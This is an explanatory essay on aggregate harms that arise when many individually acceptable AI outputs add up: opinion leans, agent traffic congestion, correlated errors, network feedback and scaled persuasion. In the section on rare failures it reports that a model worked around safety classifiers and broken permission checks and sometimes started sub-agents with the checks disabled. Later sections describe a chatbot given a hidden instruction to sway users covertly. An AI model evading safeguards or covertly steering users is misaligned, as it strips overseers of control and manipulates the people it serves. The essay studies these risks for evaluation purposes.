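# Aggregate harms from AI actions that are acceptable one at a time

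## What aggregate harm means and why tests of single outputs miss it

Aggregate harm is harm that many actions produce together, even though each would pass a reasonable review on its own. Traffic and overfishing are familiar examples. Aggregate harm matters for AI because one model can answer questions and carry out tasks for enormous numbers of people at once. Here, a single action means one reply, recommendation, web request or other step by one running copy of a model.

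Suppose someone asks a chatbot how rent control works. The reply is accurate and covers the arguments on both sides, but it describes the policy a little more favourably than a neutral writer would. An editor would accept this reply on its own. However, the model gives much the same reply to everyone who asks, so if the wording influences readers' opinions at all, it shifts them in the same direction, perhaps in the weeks before a vote.

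Another example is an agent (a program that lets a model carry out tasks by itself) that fetches one page from a small museum's website to check the opening hours. The server handles the request in a fraction of a second. When a few million agents make similar requests, the site slows down for visitors and the museum pays more for hosting.

The harm can also come from lost variety. If a biologist asks an assistant which of two sound statistical methods to use, either answer is fine. But if most biologists get the same answer, any weakness in that method affects much of the field's research, and there are few studies using the other method that might expose it.

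### Three conditions

A case counts as aggregate harm when it meets three conditions:

- Each action passes review. A competent person who saw the request and the response, and nothing else, would approve.
- The total leaves people worse off than they would have been without it.
- Nobody could find the harm in any one record.

The requirement that people end up worse off does more work than it seems to. A million people who receive the same correct answer have suffered nothing, and advice exists to change what people think and do. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, ask how individually acceptable outputs can add up to severe harm, and they warn against treating repetition itself as the harm. An assessment has to name an adverse outcome and then examine its relation to AI use. (Whether a contribution too small to notice can be wrong in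 itself is a separate puzzle in moral philosophy.)

Some early real examples come from public services. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) collects 84 recent surges in demand that officials or reputable secondary sources attribute to AI use. Some German social courts, for instance, say a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 was largely due to AI-generated claims, each of which is an ordinary filing on its own. The paper does not estimate how much of any surge AI caused. Some surges may also not be harmful, since some of the extra claimants may be entitled to the money and would never have filed without help. Even so, *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2026) counts the flooding of agencies with paralysing volumes of input among the risks that arise from widespread deployment rather than from individual outputs.

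The log entry for one page request looks the same whether the server received ten such requests that minute or ten million, so even a more careful reviewer could not tell the difference from that entry alone. Li and colleagues add that no striking event draws attention to this kind of harm, and that other influences on the same people make it hard to work out what the AI contributed. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) also point out in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that gradual failures can wear down the habits and institutions that would otherwise have caught them. For example, users who get satisfactory answers week after week may stop checking them.

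### Rare failures, split tasks and cascades

It is easy to confuse aggregate harm with three other problems, each of which needs a different remedy.

A rare kind of bad output will occur many times once a model has enough users. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives this as one reason near-perfect behaviour may not be good enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting sub-agents with the checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean nearly a hundred cases per million.

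*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows how misleading a single sample can be. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to several small open models. When they took one reply per request, choosing the most likely next word at every step, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random replies per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Each of these harmful replies would fail a review, so evaluators can find them by sampling more. More sampling would not reveal the harm in the rent-control example, because every reply would be acceptable when reviewed alone.

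A harmful task can also reach a model as a series of requests that are each acceptable. Großmann imagines a small hacking group that gets into unfamiliar software by asking a model to explain the architecture, read some logs and adapt existing code. Each request is permissible, but the group has a plan, and together the requests lead to an intrusion that no reviewer would approve. A provider that connects the group's requests might recognise the plan. People who ask about rent control share no plan, so connecting all of any one person's requests would reveal nothing.

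Finally, in a chain of failures, one system passes an error or distortion to the next. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work, and an outside service classifies the combination as a crisis. The company's server passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply, and the episode ends with a formal report on file. Ordinary stress has become a high-priority case, although no component behaved strangely given its input.

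Neumann and Singh argue that the usual evaluations are poorly suited to catching this. Some test the underlying model, or one component such as a safety filter, while leaving the rest unchanged. Others test the finished application as a black box, which may show that something went wrong but not how. Different firms control different components, and each firm sees mainly its own. The path through the components can also change from one request to the next, especially when an agent chooses its tools as it works. Neumann and Singh therefore want evaluators to supplement model tests by tracing data through the points where components meet and by varying the configurations. Their argument is persuasive for the problem they address, but that problem differs from aggregate harm. It can injure one employee in a single incident, and an investigator with access to every firm's logs could reconstruct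 it. Aggregate harm can occur without a fault in any component or connection, and it appears only when many separate cases are added up.

### How a safety evaluation works and what it leaves out

In a standard safety evaluation, researchers begin with a fixed set of prompts, such as requests for dangerous help mixed with harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The model produces one output for each prompt. A grader, who may be a person or another model working from written criteria, marks each output as acceptable or not. The evaluator then reports the acceptable share as a pass rate:

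P = (1/n) Σ g(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where n is the number of prompts, xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the output, and g is the grader's verdict, 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable.

AI companies still base much of their reported safety evidence on tests of single outputs. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives results for harmful and benign single-turn requests (a turn is one message with its reply), then for longer conversations and several kinds of bias. In July 2026 Anthropic summarised Claude Opus 5's behaviour by its rates of harmless responses and needless refusals. OpenAI used a similar pair of measures in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. Tests of single outputs are a sensible way to catch outputs that nobody should receive.

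The formula doesn't include the number of users, so a model gets the same score whether a thousand people use it or a billion. It also doesn't measure similarity between copies of the model. If one model always answers the biologist's question with the same method and another recommends each method half the time, both score 100% because the grader accepts both methods, but only the first would push a whole field towards a single choice. The formula also leaves out third parties, such as the museum that pays for the extra traffic, because the grader reads only the exchange between the user and the model.

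Tests of political even-handedness can detect a consistent tilt across many prompts, but they don't show how many people will encounter it or whether it will change their minds. Anthropic also tested whether its model could run influence campaigns, but that test concerned malicious use, and the company considered the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticise static, single-turn testing in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*. Their main example is a student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Every reply passes a standard evaluation, yet the whole exchange could gradually shape the student's decisions and emotional dependence. A slight bias that hardly matters in one answer may also affect a recruiter who encounters it repeatedly, and some behaviours appear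 only after several turns. They argue that existing multi-turn tests do not solve this problem because many of them assume a user with bad intentions.

They also object that standard test sets treat all users as one universal user, although people differ in expertise and state of mind, and models adapt to those differences. They add that the tests lack construct validity, meaning that they do not measure the thing at issue. For example, a grader can identify manipulative language in a reply but cannot tell from the reply alone whether it changed anyone's decision.

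They propose building evaluations around realistic scenarios and measuring effects on people through controlled studies, records of real conversations or simulated users. They would keep static tests. Once an experiment with people has linked a pattern of wording to an effect, evaluators can look for that pattern in single outputs with little effort. This seems right, and it means that the value of an output test depends on evidence gathered from people beforehand.

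Longer studies do not always find harm. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study in which repeated use of sycophantic (overly agreeable) AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. They also cite a four-week randomised study by Fang and colleagues, which found no significant effects from the types of chatbot and conversation it assigned. Heavier users in that study fared worse, but they chose how much to use the chatbot, so their use may not have been the cause.

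### One model and many users

Even a very good interactive evaluation follows people one at a time, so it can reveal what builds up over one person's history but not much of the aggregate harm that builds up across people who never meet. Such harm has had little attention. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work in AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers that engaged across the two fields with the theme that individual safety does not establish collective safety, making it the rarest theme in the review.

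Slightly slanted advice is more of a safety concern when it comes from many copies of one AI model than when it comes from many people. People slant in different directions. One friend likes rent control and another hates it, so much of the slant cancels out. If the slants are independent and centred on zero, their average shrinks towards zero as the number of advisers grows. Copies of one model version share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so a slant they have in common stays the same size however many copies are running.

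People also tire, and their time costs money. Großmann points out that many institutions rely on that friction: anyone could always have filed hundreds of comments or applications, but hardly anyone did.

The contrast is a matter of degree. Newspapers and textbooks also give many readers the same slant, and answers from copies of a model vary with chance, the user's wording and any stored memory of earlier conversations. Central control also has an advantage, because a provider can correct every copy it runs with one update, which nobody can do with a million separate advisers.

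Four quantities help to describe a particular case. Reach is the number of people, agents or sites that a deployed model can affect in a given period. The European Union's AI Act includes reach in its definition of systemic risk, and *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) uses that definition for its review. The exposure rate is the share of those within reach who encounter the action. The effect per exposure is the average change that each encounter causes. Lean is a model's consistent tendency to favour one of several defensible options.

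With invented numbers, the rent-control case might involve a chatbot that reaches 50 million adults in a month, 2% of whom ask about the policy. Its lean would be the recurring, slightly favourable wording, and each exposure might shift support by a fifth of a point on a hundred-point scale. Multiplying such figures into a total takes care, because effects can fade and a small change sometimes matters only once it pushes something over a threshold. Evaluators can estimate lean from outputs alone if they compare many of them, but they need forecasts or records of use to estimate reach and the exposure rate, and experiments on the people or sites concerned to estimate the effect per exposure.

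## Projecting a total from a single action

To estimate before release what a model's ordinary actions will add up to, an evaluator has to combine tests of the model with estimates of how people will use it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose an outcome that could get worse, such as a website's response time, and collect realistic requests that bear on it.
2. Run the model many times on each request, with the settings and instructions of the finished product.
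3. Score the outputs and average the scores to find the model's lean.
4. Measure how alike the outputs of different copies are.
5. Estimate reach, the exposure rate and the effect per exposure.
6. Work out how the effects combine, and calculate the total with an error range.

The last step, projecting a total from a single action, can affect the estimate more than any of the measurements. Sometimes the total is the sum of the individual effects. But requests can also overload a shared resource, errors shared by copies of a model don't average out, and outputs can change what people later write and ask.

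### Testing the model

A provider that already has a model in use can take its test requests from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off de-identified ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They used a grader to count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred, and took that rate as their forecast. Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate after release.

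The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The researchers predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies the model would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, but they later found a rate of 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product, which engineers can reduce. Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was more useful where behaviour changed, beating that assumption for 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

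These forecasts concern faults that a grader can spot in one reply, but an evaluator can also use the replies to measure an overall bias. Researchers without access to private logs can start from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In the OpenAI tests, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

Researchers can also build requests out of real ones. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates (such as a request for a blog post about some issue) from requests people had typed, and combined them into 2.49 million prompts. They collected five replies to each prompt in a smaller subset, and a classifier rated each reply on a five-point scale from wholly in favour to wholly against. They counted a stance as consistent if at least half the replies on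 an issue shared it. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, had a consistent stance on 180 of the 212 issues, and 69 of those stances were neutral. A projection also requires measuring how far the model leans, which is the average distance between its replies and a neutral one. Some leans are welcome, such as a consistent stance against domestic violence.

The test should include the product's instructions because they can create a lean. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examined a feature on X that has Grok explain a post, using 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's explanations supported the post's side about 24 percentage points more often when the post was pro-life. X's published instructions included a line asking for "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Without that line, the difference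 was no longer statistically significant.

Estimating an average takes less testing than estimating the severity of a rare event. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts how bad the worst of up to 90,000 prompts will be from tests of 1,000 or fewer, by fitting a curve to the ten riskiest prompts and extending it. A model's average lean can be estimated without this extrapolation. If scores have a standard deviation of about one point, the average of 10,000 independent replies has a standard error of about 0.01 points. Replies to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so adding prompts helps more than adding replies per prompt.

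The fourth step measures homogeneity, or how similar outputs or choices are. This is easy when there are few options. If a model always recommends the same statistical method to biologists, any two copies always agree. If it recommends one method in 90% of replies and another in 10%, two copies agree 82% of the time. With an even split, they agree half the time.

Free text is harder to compare. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested models on 100 open-ended requests and reported that single models repeat themselves and that different models give similar answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the comparison was too easy, because it set answers to one prompt against answers to unrelated prompts, and any two answers to the same question have a good deal in common. They still found some extra similarity with a stricter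 comparison, but they leave open whether the "hivemind" is real. For a projection, a more useful yardstick would be answers that different people wrote to the same prompt, since the model replaces those people as advisers.

### When effects simply add up

The simplest projection is a product of three numbers:

total effect = reach × exposure rate × effect per exposure

In the rent-control example, 2% of 50 million adults is one million people. Each moves by 0.2 points on the hundred-point scale, for a total of 200,000 points, or an average of 0.004 points across all 50 million adults.

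Whether that shift matters depends on how many votes it changes. Suppose support is spread evenly along the scale and anyone above 50 votes for rent control. A shift of 0.2 points then moves 0.2% of the million people above 50, changing 2,000 votes. If most people hold firm views near either end, the same shift changes hardly any votes. The effects of repeated exposure may not add up in full either. If someone asks every month and half of the accumulated shift fades before they ask again, the total levels off at 0.4 points.

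Exposure rates are easy to misread. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a grader that the company ran on about 500 test prompts and a sample of real traffic. The company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. That count includes recipes and computer code, so the rate among people who ask about politics must be higher. A grader designed to detect recognisable bias might also well pass the rent-control answer, because it is only slightly favourable. In that case the right exposure rate is the 2% who ask about the policy, since all of them get the slightly favourable answer.

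The error range comes from the uncertainty in each input. Suppose the evaluator is 95% sure that reach and the exposure rate are each within a factor of two of the estimate, and that the effect per exposure is within a factor of five. If the three errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the evaluator can square the logarithms of the factors, add them and take the square root to get the logarithm of the combined factor. The combined factor is about 6.6, so the range around a total of 200,000 points runs from about 30,000 to 1.3 million. Knowing reach exactly would reduce the factor only to about 5.8, because most of the uncertainty is in the effect per exposure.

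This shortcut fails if the effect might be zero or in the opposite direction. The evaluator can instead draw a plausible value for each input at random, multiply the values together, repeat this thousands of times, and report the range of the products. If the range for the effect per exposure includes zero, the range for the total will too.

### Congestion

Multiplication can go badly wrong when actions compete for a limited resource. In the basic model of a queue, requests arrive at random, a server handles them one at a time, and handling times vary at random. The mean delay, counting both waiting and handling, is

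mean delay = 1 / (capacity − load)

If the museum's server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 90, the mean delay is 0.1 seconds. At 99 requests a second it is 1 second, so 10% more requests make the mean delay ten times as long. This happens because random arrivals come in bunches, and the server needs spare capacity to clear the backlog after each bunch. The backlog shrinks by ten requests a second when the server receives 90, but by only one a second when it receives 99.

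Most of the extra delay falls on other visitors. The combined delay of all requests that arrive in a second is the load times the mean delay. Differentiating this with respect to load gives the delay that one more request adds, which is capacity / (capacity − load)².

| Load (requests per second) | Mean delay | Combined delay added by one more request |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
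| 90 | 0.1 seconds | 1 second |
| 95 | 0.2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 99 | 1 second | 100 seconds |

An agent that sends one more request at a load of 99 waits about a second for its page and adds about 99 seconds to everyone else's combined wait. At a load of 50, the same request causes 1/2,500 as much total waiting.

A small trial can therefore mislead. A tester who raised the load from 50 to 60 would see the mean delay rise by 0.005 seconds. A linear projection from 50 to 99 would give a rise of about 0.025 seconds, but the true rise is 0.98 seconds.

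If the load reaches capacity, the formula no longer applies, and the queue grows until visitors give up or the server rejects requests. The basic model also leaves out stored copies of popular pages and extra servers, which reduce the delay, and agents that all run their errands on the hour, which increase the delay at the same average load because they arrive in larger bunches. To find out how close a real site is to its limit, an evaluator would need measurements of its load and capacity.

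### Shared error

Suppose a million farmers ask an assistant when to sow, and each answer is typically wrong by a week, sometimes early and sometimes late. Like independent slants, independent errors would nearly cancel, but copies may all err in the same direction in the same year. The variance of the average error is

variance = s² [r + (1 − r)/N]

where N is the number of copies, s is the standard deviation of one copy's error, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two copies. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The formula assumes that every pair has the same correlation.)

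If N is one million, s is 1 week and the errors are independent (r is zero), the average has a standard deviation of 0.001 weeks, or about ten minutes. If r is only 0.05, the standard deviation is about 0.22 weeks, or a day and a half. More copies do not help, because only the second term in the brackets shrinks as N grows.

Shared error, unlike a lean, has no fixed direction. A lean towards early sowing would show up in the average over many years, but a shared error might make all the copies too early this year and too late the next. To find it, an evaluator has to compare the copies' errors case by case.

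By the same formula, N copies are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent advisers, which can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.05, a million copies are worth 20 independent advisers. Measured correlations are often much higher. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave small open models questions with one right and one wrong answer. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten forecasters from different models about 2.2.

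They also let copies of one model bet against each other in a simulated market. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than one copy alone. Their questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which may have raised the correlations. For one model, turning up the setting that controls randomness, within its ordinary range, lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54.

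*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different forecasting models. By the formula above, someone who consults three of them gets the equivalent of about 1.2 independent opinions. (The paper gives 1.3, which is the ceiling for any number of models.)

Correlation is not harmful in itself. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had language models trade in a simulated market. They separated the part of each trade that responded to the gap between price and true value from the part that did not. Across seven models, averaging could not reduce the variance of the second part below 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model. Even so, when the traders had accurate information, adding more of them brought the price closer to the true value.

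The researchers then gave every trader commentary that wrongly claimed the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told them to trade on a lower figure. When language models were the only traders besides the market maker, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. This was a severe test because the commentary amounted to an instruction, but it shows how much pricing accuracy depends on whether the shared information is right.

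A projection also needs the correlation between people's actions, which may be lower than the correlation between model outputs. For example, farmers who check a model's advice against their own soil make decisions that are less correlated than the advice itself.

### Feedback through a social network

The calculations so far assume that a model's outputs don't affect later requests. That assumption can fail for writing tools on social platforms. A model polishes a user's post and slightly shifts the opinion it expresses. Other users read the post, adjust their views, and write posts that the model shifts again. The shift can also spread to people who neither use the tool nor read anything it edited, through friends who did. Such an effect on people who were not exposed is called a spillover.

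Tsirtsis and colleagues represent each person's opinion as a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Everyone begins with an innate opinion and updates it in rounds:

new opinion = λ × innate opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of neighbours' posts

Here λ is the person's stubbornness, a number between 0 and 1. Someone near 1 hardly changes their opinion, and someone near 0 mostly follows the neighbours. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen introduced this standard model in 1990. In its original form, posts match their writers' opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues add a step in which an AI tool changes the opinion that a post expresses.

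In their simplest version everyone uses the tool, everyone is equally stubborn, and friends influence each other equally. The tool pulls each post part of the way towards a fixed point that the AI treats as neutral. If m is the weight that the original opinion keeps after the edit, and B is the average tilt from editing everyone's innate opinion once, the average opinion eventually shifts by

shift = B × (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ))

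Suppose m is 0.9, stubbornness is 0.3, and one round of editing tilts the average post by 0.03. People give 70% of the weight to what they read, so the average opinion moves by 0.021. In the next round the tool edits posts that already reflect this shift, and the average opinion moves again by 63% as much (0.7 × 0.9). Each later shift is also 63% of the one before, and together the shifts add up to about 0.057, or 1.9 times the original tilt. This multiplier rises to 4.7 if stubbornness is 0.1 and falls to 0.9 if it is 0.5, in which case the network slightly weakens the tilt.

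For a more realistic version, the researchers measured how real models tilt the opinions in posts they edit. They asked nine models to improve human-written posts while keeping the author's voice and meaning, and used five classifiers to score the opinion in each post before and after. Gemma-3-12b-it, a small open model from Google, moved posts towards support on five of six topics, including abortion and feminism, and towards opposition on atheism. The researchers fitted a curve to these before-and-after scores and used it to stand in for the AI tool in a simulation.

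The simulated users were connected as in a real Twitter network with 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower connections. Each user's stubbornness varied a little around a chosen average. Innate opinions clustered around 0.75 for supporters and 0.25 for opponents. A fixed share of users, the adopters, ran every post through the tool, and the rest never did. Each simulation lasted 100 rounds, and the researchers repeated it 20 times.

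The runs differed in topic, share of adopters, average stubbornness and share of initial supporters. In one set of runs on abortion, 40% of users began as supporters and average stubbornness was 0.3. Without the tool, average opinion stayed on the opposing side, but it became more favourable as the share of adopters grew. Across topics, a stronger tilt went with a larger shift in average opinion.

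The researchers then compared 60% adoption of the tool with no adoption. On abortion, the shift always followed the tool's tilt, and it was larger when people were less stubborn. It was largest where the two camps were nearly equal and the tool favoured the smaller one. At its largest, the shift was 8.9 times the one-off tilt. Simulations on Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar patterns.

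The size of these results depends largely on how stubborn the simulated users are. In the simple version, a multiplier of 8.9 requires a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, meaning that people give about nine-tenths or more of the weight to what they read from others. The simulated users also get no news from outside the network, never discount a post because it sounds machine-written, and encounter the same tool for 100 rounds. LinkedIn, whose post-improving feature inspired the study, withdrew the feature after a little more than two years.

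Another weak point is that the simulated adopters are a random draw from both camps and accept every edit. In practice, opponents of feminism would probably stop using a tool that often reversed their position. Gemma-3-12b-it turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts in favour, and the newer gpt-5.6-luna flipped 19%. The researchers left out edits that flipped a post to the opposite side, reasoning that few authors would share them, although the measured tilts looked similar with the flips included.

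The opinion scores measure how confident the classifiers are that a post is in favour, so a clearer post can score higher without expressing a stronger view. The score of one wry post tagged "#feminist" rose from 0.70 to 0.97 after editing, mostly because the post became more explicit.

In an extension, the researchers let people become less stubborn as their neighbours' posts moved away from their innate opinion, and use the tool less as their views became stronger. The average final opinion was further in the direction of the tilt when strong views reduced tool use more sharply, and when stubbornness declined less. For these runs, the researchers reported the final average rather than its distance from a run without AI, so the results don't show how much of the difference the tool caused.

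### Feedback in simulated discussions

Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, replace the equations with language models that simulate people. Each simulated person has a profile of traits such as age, education, religion and political position. The person rates a controversial statement on a five-point scale and gives a short reason. In each round the person hears one other person's rating and reason and, in most conditions, an AI assistant's as well. The prompt for the next rating includes the person's last four encounters. A discussion runs for seven rounds after the opening one.

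The researchers told the assistant to agree with the user, disagree or stay neutral. They also varied whether it knew the user's profile, the user's latest answer or nothing about the user. Some groups had four very similar members. Others had seven, including a few who differed a lot from the person at the centre, though people still talked most often to those like themselves. The study covered 50 statements, three open models and 50,000 group discussions, including a condition without an assistant for comparison.

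The outcome was the absolute difference between the final average rating with an assistant and without one. In mixed groups, a neutral assistant that knew nothing about the user made a difference of 0.069 points. One that disagreed made a difference of 0.123 points, which rose to 0.211 when it had the user's profile (p < 0.001). Giving the disagreeing assistant only the user's latest answer did not increase the difference, which was 0.098. An assistant that agreed also had more influence with a profile, but less than one that disagreed, possibly because people who already agree strongly can't move much further.

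In groups of similar people, the neutral assistant had a much larger effect, 0.123 points against 0.069 in mixed groups. Grisold and Schneider explain that similar people push one another towards extremes and a neutral voice pulls them back. If so, part of the measured influence is a benefit, and the same assistant can have quite different effects depending on who is talking to whom.

All these differences are small on a five-point scale, and taking absolute values tends to overstate them. Chance variation between two runs always counts as a positive difference, and movements in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. An assistant that pushed half the statements up and half down would look as influential as one that pushed them all the same way, although only the second favors one direction.

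The design leaves out two inputs that drive the network model. Grisold and Schneider did not vary adoption, so an assistant is either part of the discussion or absent. They also did not set stubbornness, which emerges from how a language model plays a person with a given profile and four remembered encounters. A longer memory or a different prompt might change how stubborn that person is.

### How far simulated people can stand in for real ones

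Experiments with human subjects have supported the Friedkin–Johnsen model of how people influence one another. They did not test the added AI step, and nobody has measured how stubborn the users in these networks are on these topics. The equations are therefore more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting the size of a shift. The main lesson for an evaluator is that a tilt measured once can understate or overstate the long-run effect, depending on how stubborn the users are.

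Language models can simulate people reacting to the content of an argument, which the equations cannot do. But these simulations tend to understate the differences between social groups, and the simulated people may respond to persuasion in ways that real people would not. Grisold and Schneider warn against treating their findings as direct evidence about real groups.

Their own checks support the warning. The three models broadly agreed on which kinds of assistant had the most influence, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.96. They agreed less on the statements on which opinion moved most, with correlations of only 0.30 to 0.38. An evaluator might reasonably use such a simulation to decide which version of an assistant to test on people first, but not to forecast how it will change opinion on rent control.

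### Inputs that are usually unknown before release

The effect per exposure is usually the largest unknown, because the results of an experiment on one topic may not apply to another. Estimating how quickly effects fade and how stubborn people are requires repeated measurements over weeks or months.

Reach and the exposure rate depend on future use. New tools, news events and the school calendar change what people ask. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more over the life of one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the product's instructions during that time may explain part of this. Records from an older chatbot also contain few examples of how people will use a new ability.

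To project congestion, a provider can count its own agents' requests, but it seldom knows a website's capacity or how many requests other companies' agents send there. To project shared error, it can measure how similar the outputs are but not how far users will follow them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that human forecasters on the platform Metaculus were still considerably more accurate than the models, so the models' shared errors did not yet dominate there. A provider also can't safely reuse the correlation from an older model, because Ross and colleagues found higher correlations among more capable models.

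When an input is unknown, an evaluator can calculate how large it would have to be for the total to matter. Suppose a shift of 10,000 votes would be a serious concern in the rent-control case. With a million people exposed and support spread evenly along the scale, each answer would have to move its reader by one point, five times the assumed effect. An experiment then only has to test whether the real effect is close to one point.

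## Persuasion and nudges across many users

Researchers have measured the effect per exposure more often for persuasion than for most other outcomes, but their results seem to disagree. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argues for a policy can move support by about 20 percentage points, while eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped similar arguments into everyday conversations moved it by about one point. Among 100 million users, a 20-point shift would equal 20 million people, and a one-point shift would equal one million.

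Much of the disagreement arises because persuasion takes two steps. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Most experiments pay people to sit through the message, so they measure only whether people accept it.

Chen and colleagues ran experiments of this kind with more than 10,000 people. In one, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. It moved views on immigration by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, about as much as a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case (0.349 points). Including the cost of getting voters' attention, the researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they concluded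 that campaigns could expand their ordinary methods much more easily, because few voters would choose to talk to a persuasive chatbot.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both steps in the same people. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and the other usual features, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After at least four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three arms:

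- **Covert (1,422 people).** The chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instruction.
- **Open (632 people).** The chatbot had no such instruction for eight weeks. Then, in the final survey, a chatbot openly argued against the user's view in one conversation.

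The hidden instruction was to mention basic income only when it fit naturally into a conversation, such as after a question about jobs or taxes. The model could do so once per conversation, in one or two sentences. A reviewer would probably have approved any one of these replies, but not the instruction behind them.

The researchers expected almost everyone in the covert arm to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. In all three arms, they then put an economics story in every user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income at least once to 60% of the covert arm. People in that arm averaged about 65 conversations, and the chatbot mentioned basic income in about two of them.

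| Change towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert mentions | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index of three questions, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same index, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero on the index, but not on the monthly payment. For the payment, the researchers lost information by reducing five possible answers to support or no support.

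Compared with the control arm, people in the covert arm rated the platform as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them (by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations), and they were slightly less willing to keep using it. However, they did not trust it any less, and the number of messages they sent did not clearly drop.

### From an assignment effect to a population

The figures for the covert arm measure the average effect of being assigned to it (the intention-to-treat effect), so they include the 40% of people in that arm who never saw any mention of basic income.

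Suppose a provider gave the same hidden instruction to a chatbot with 100 million users, and they responded as the participants did. The projection for the monthly payment is then

100 million × 0.01 = 1 million people

The confidence interval corresponds to anything from 1.6 million people moving away from the chatbot's position to 3.7 million moving toward it. Because this range includes zero, the experiment does not establish that anyone's vote would change, though it also does not rule out a shift of three million.

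It is tempting to multiply the result by 60%, since only 60% of people met the topic. That would be an error, because the assignment effect already contains the exposure rate:

assignment effect = share exposed × average effect on those exposed

Multiplying by exposure requires an estimate of the effect on the people exposed. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share with whom the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than 60% partly because some mentions of basic income did not argue that side. Velez and colleagues divided 0.034 by 0.51 and estimated an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people the chatbot argued with. This assumes that the instruction had no effect on anyone else.

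The same division turns the 1-point shift in support into an effect of about 2 points per exposure. Multiplying this effect by reach and exposure rate gives one million people again. The 2-point figure can also be used for a product with a different exposure rate. If only 10% of 100 million users encountered the argument, the projection would be about 200,000 people, with a range from 310,000 in the opposite direction to 730,000 in the intended one.

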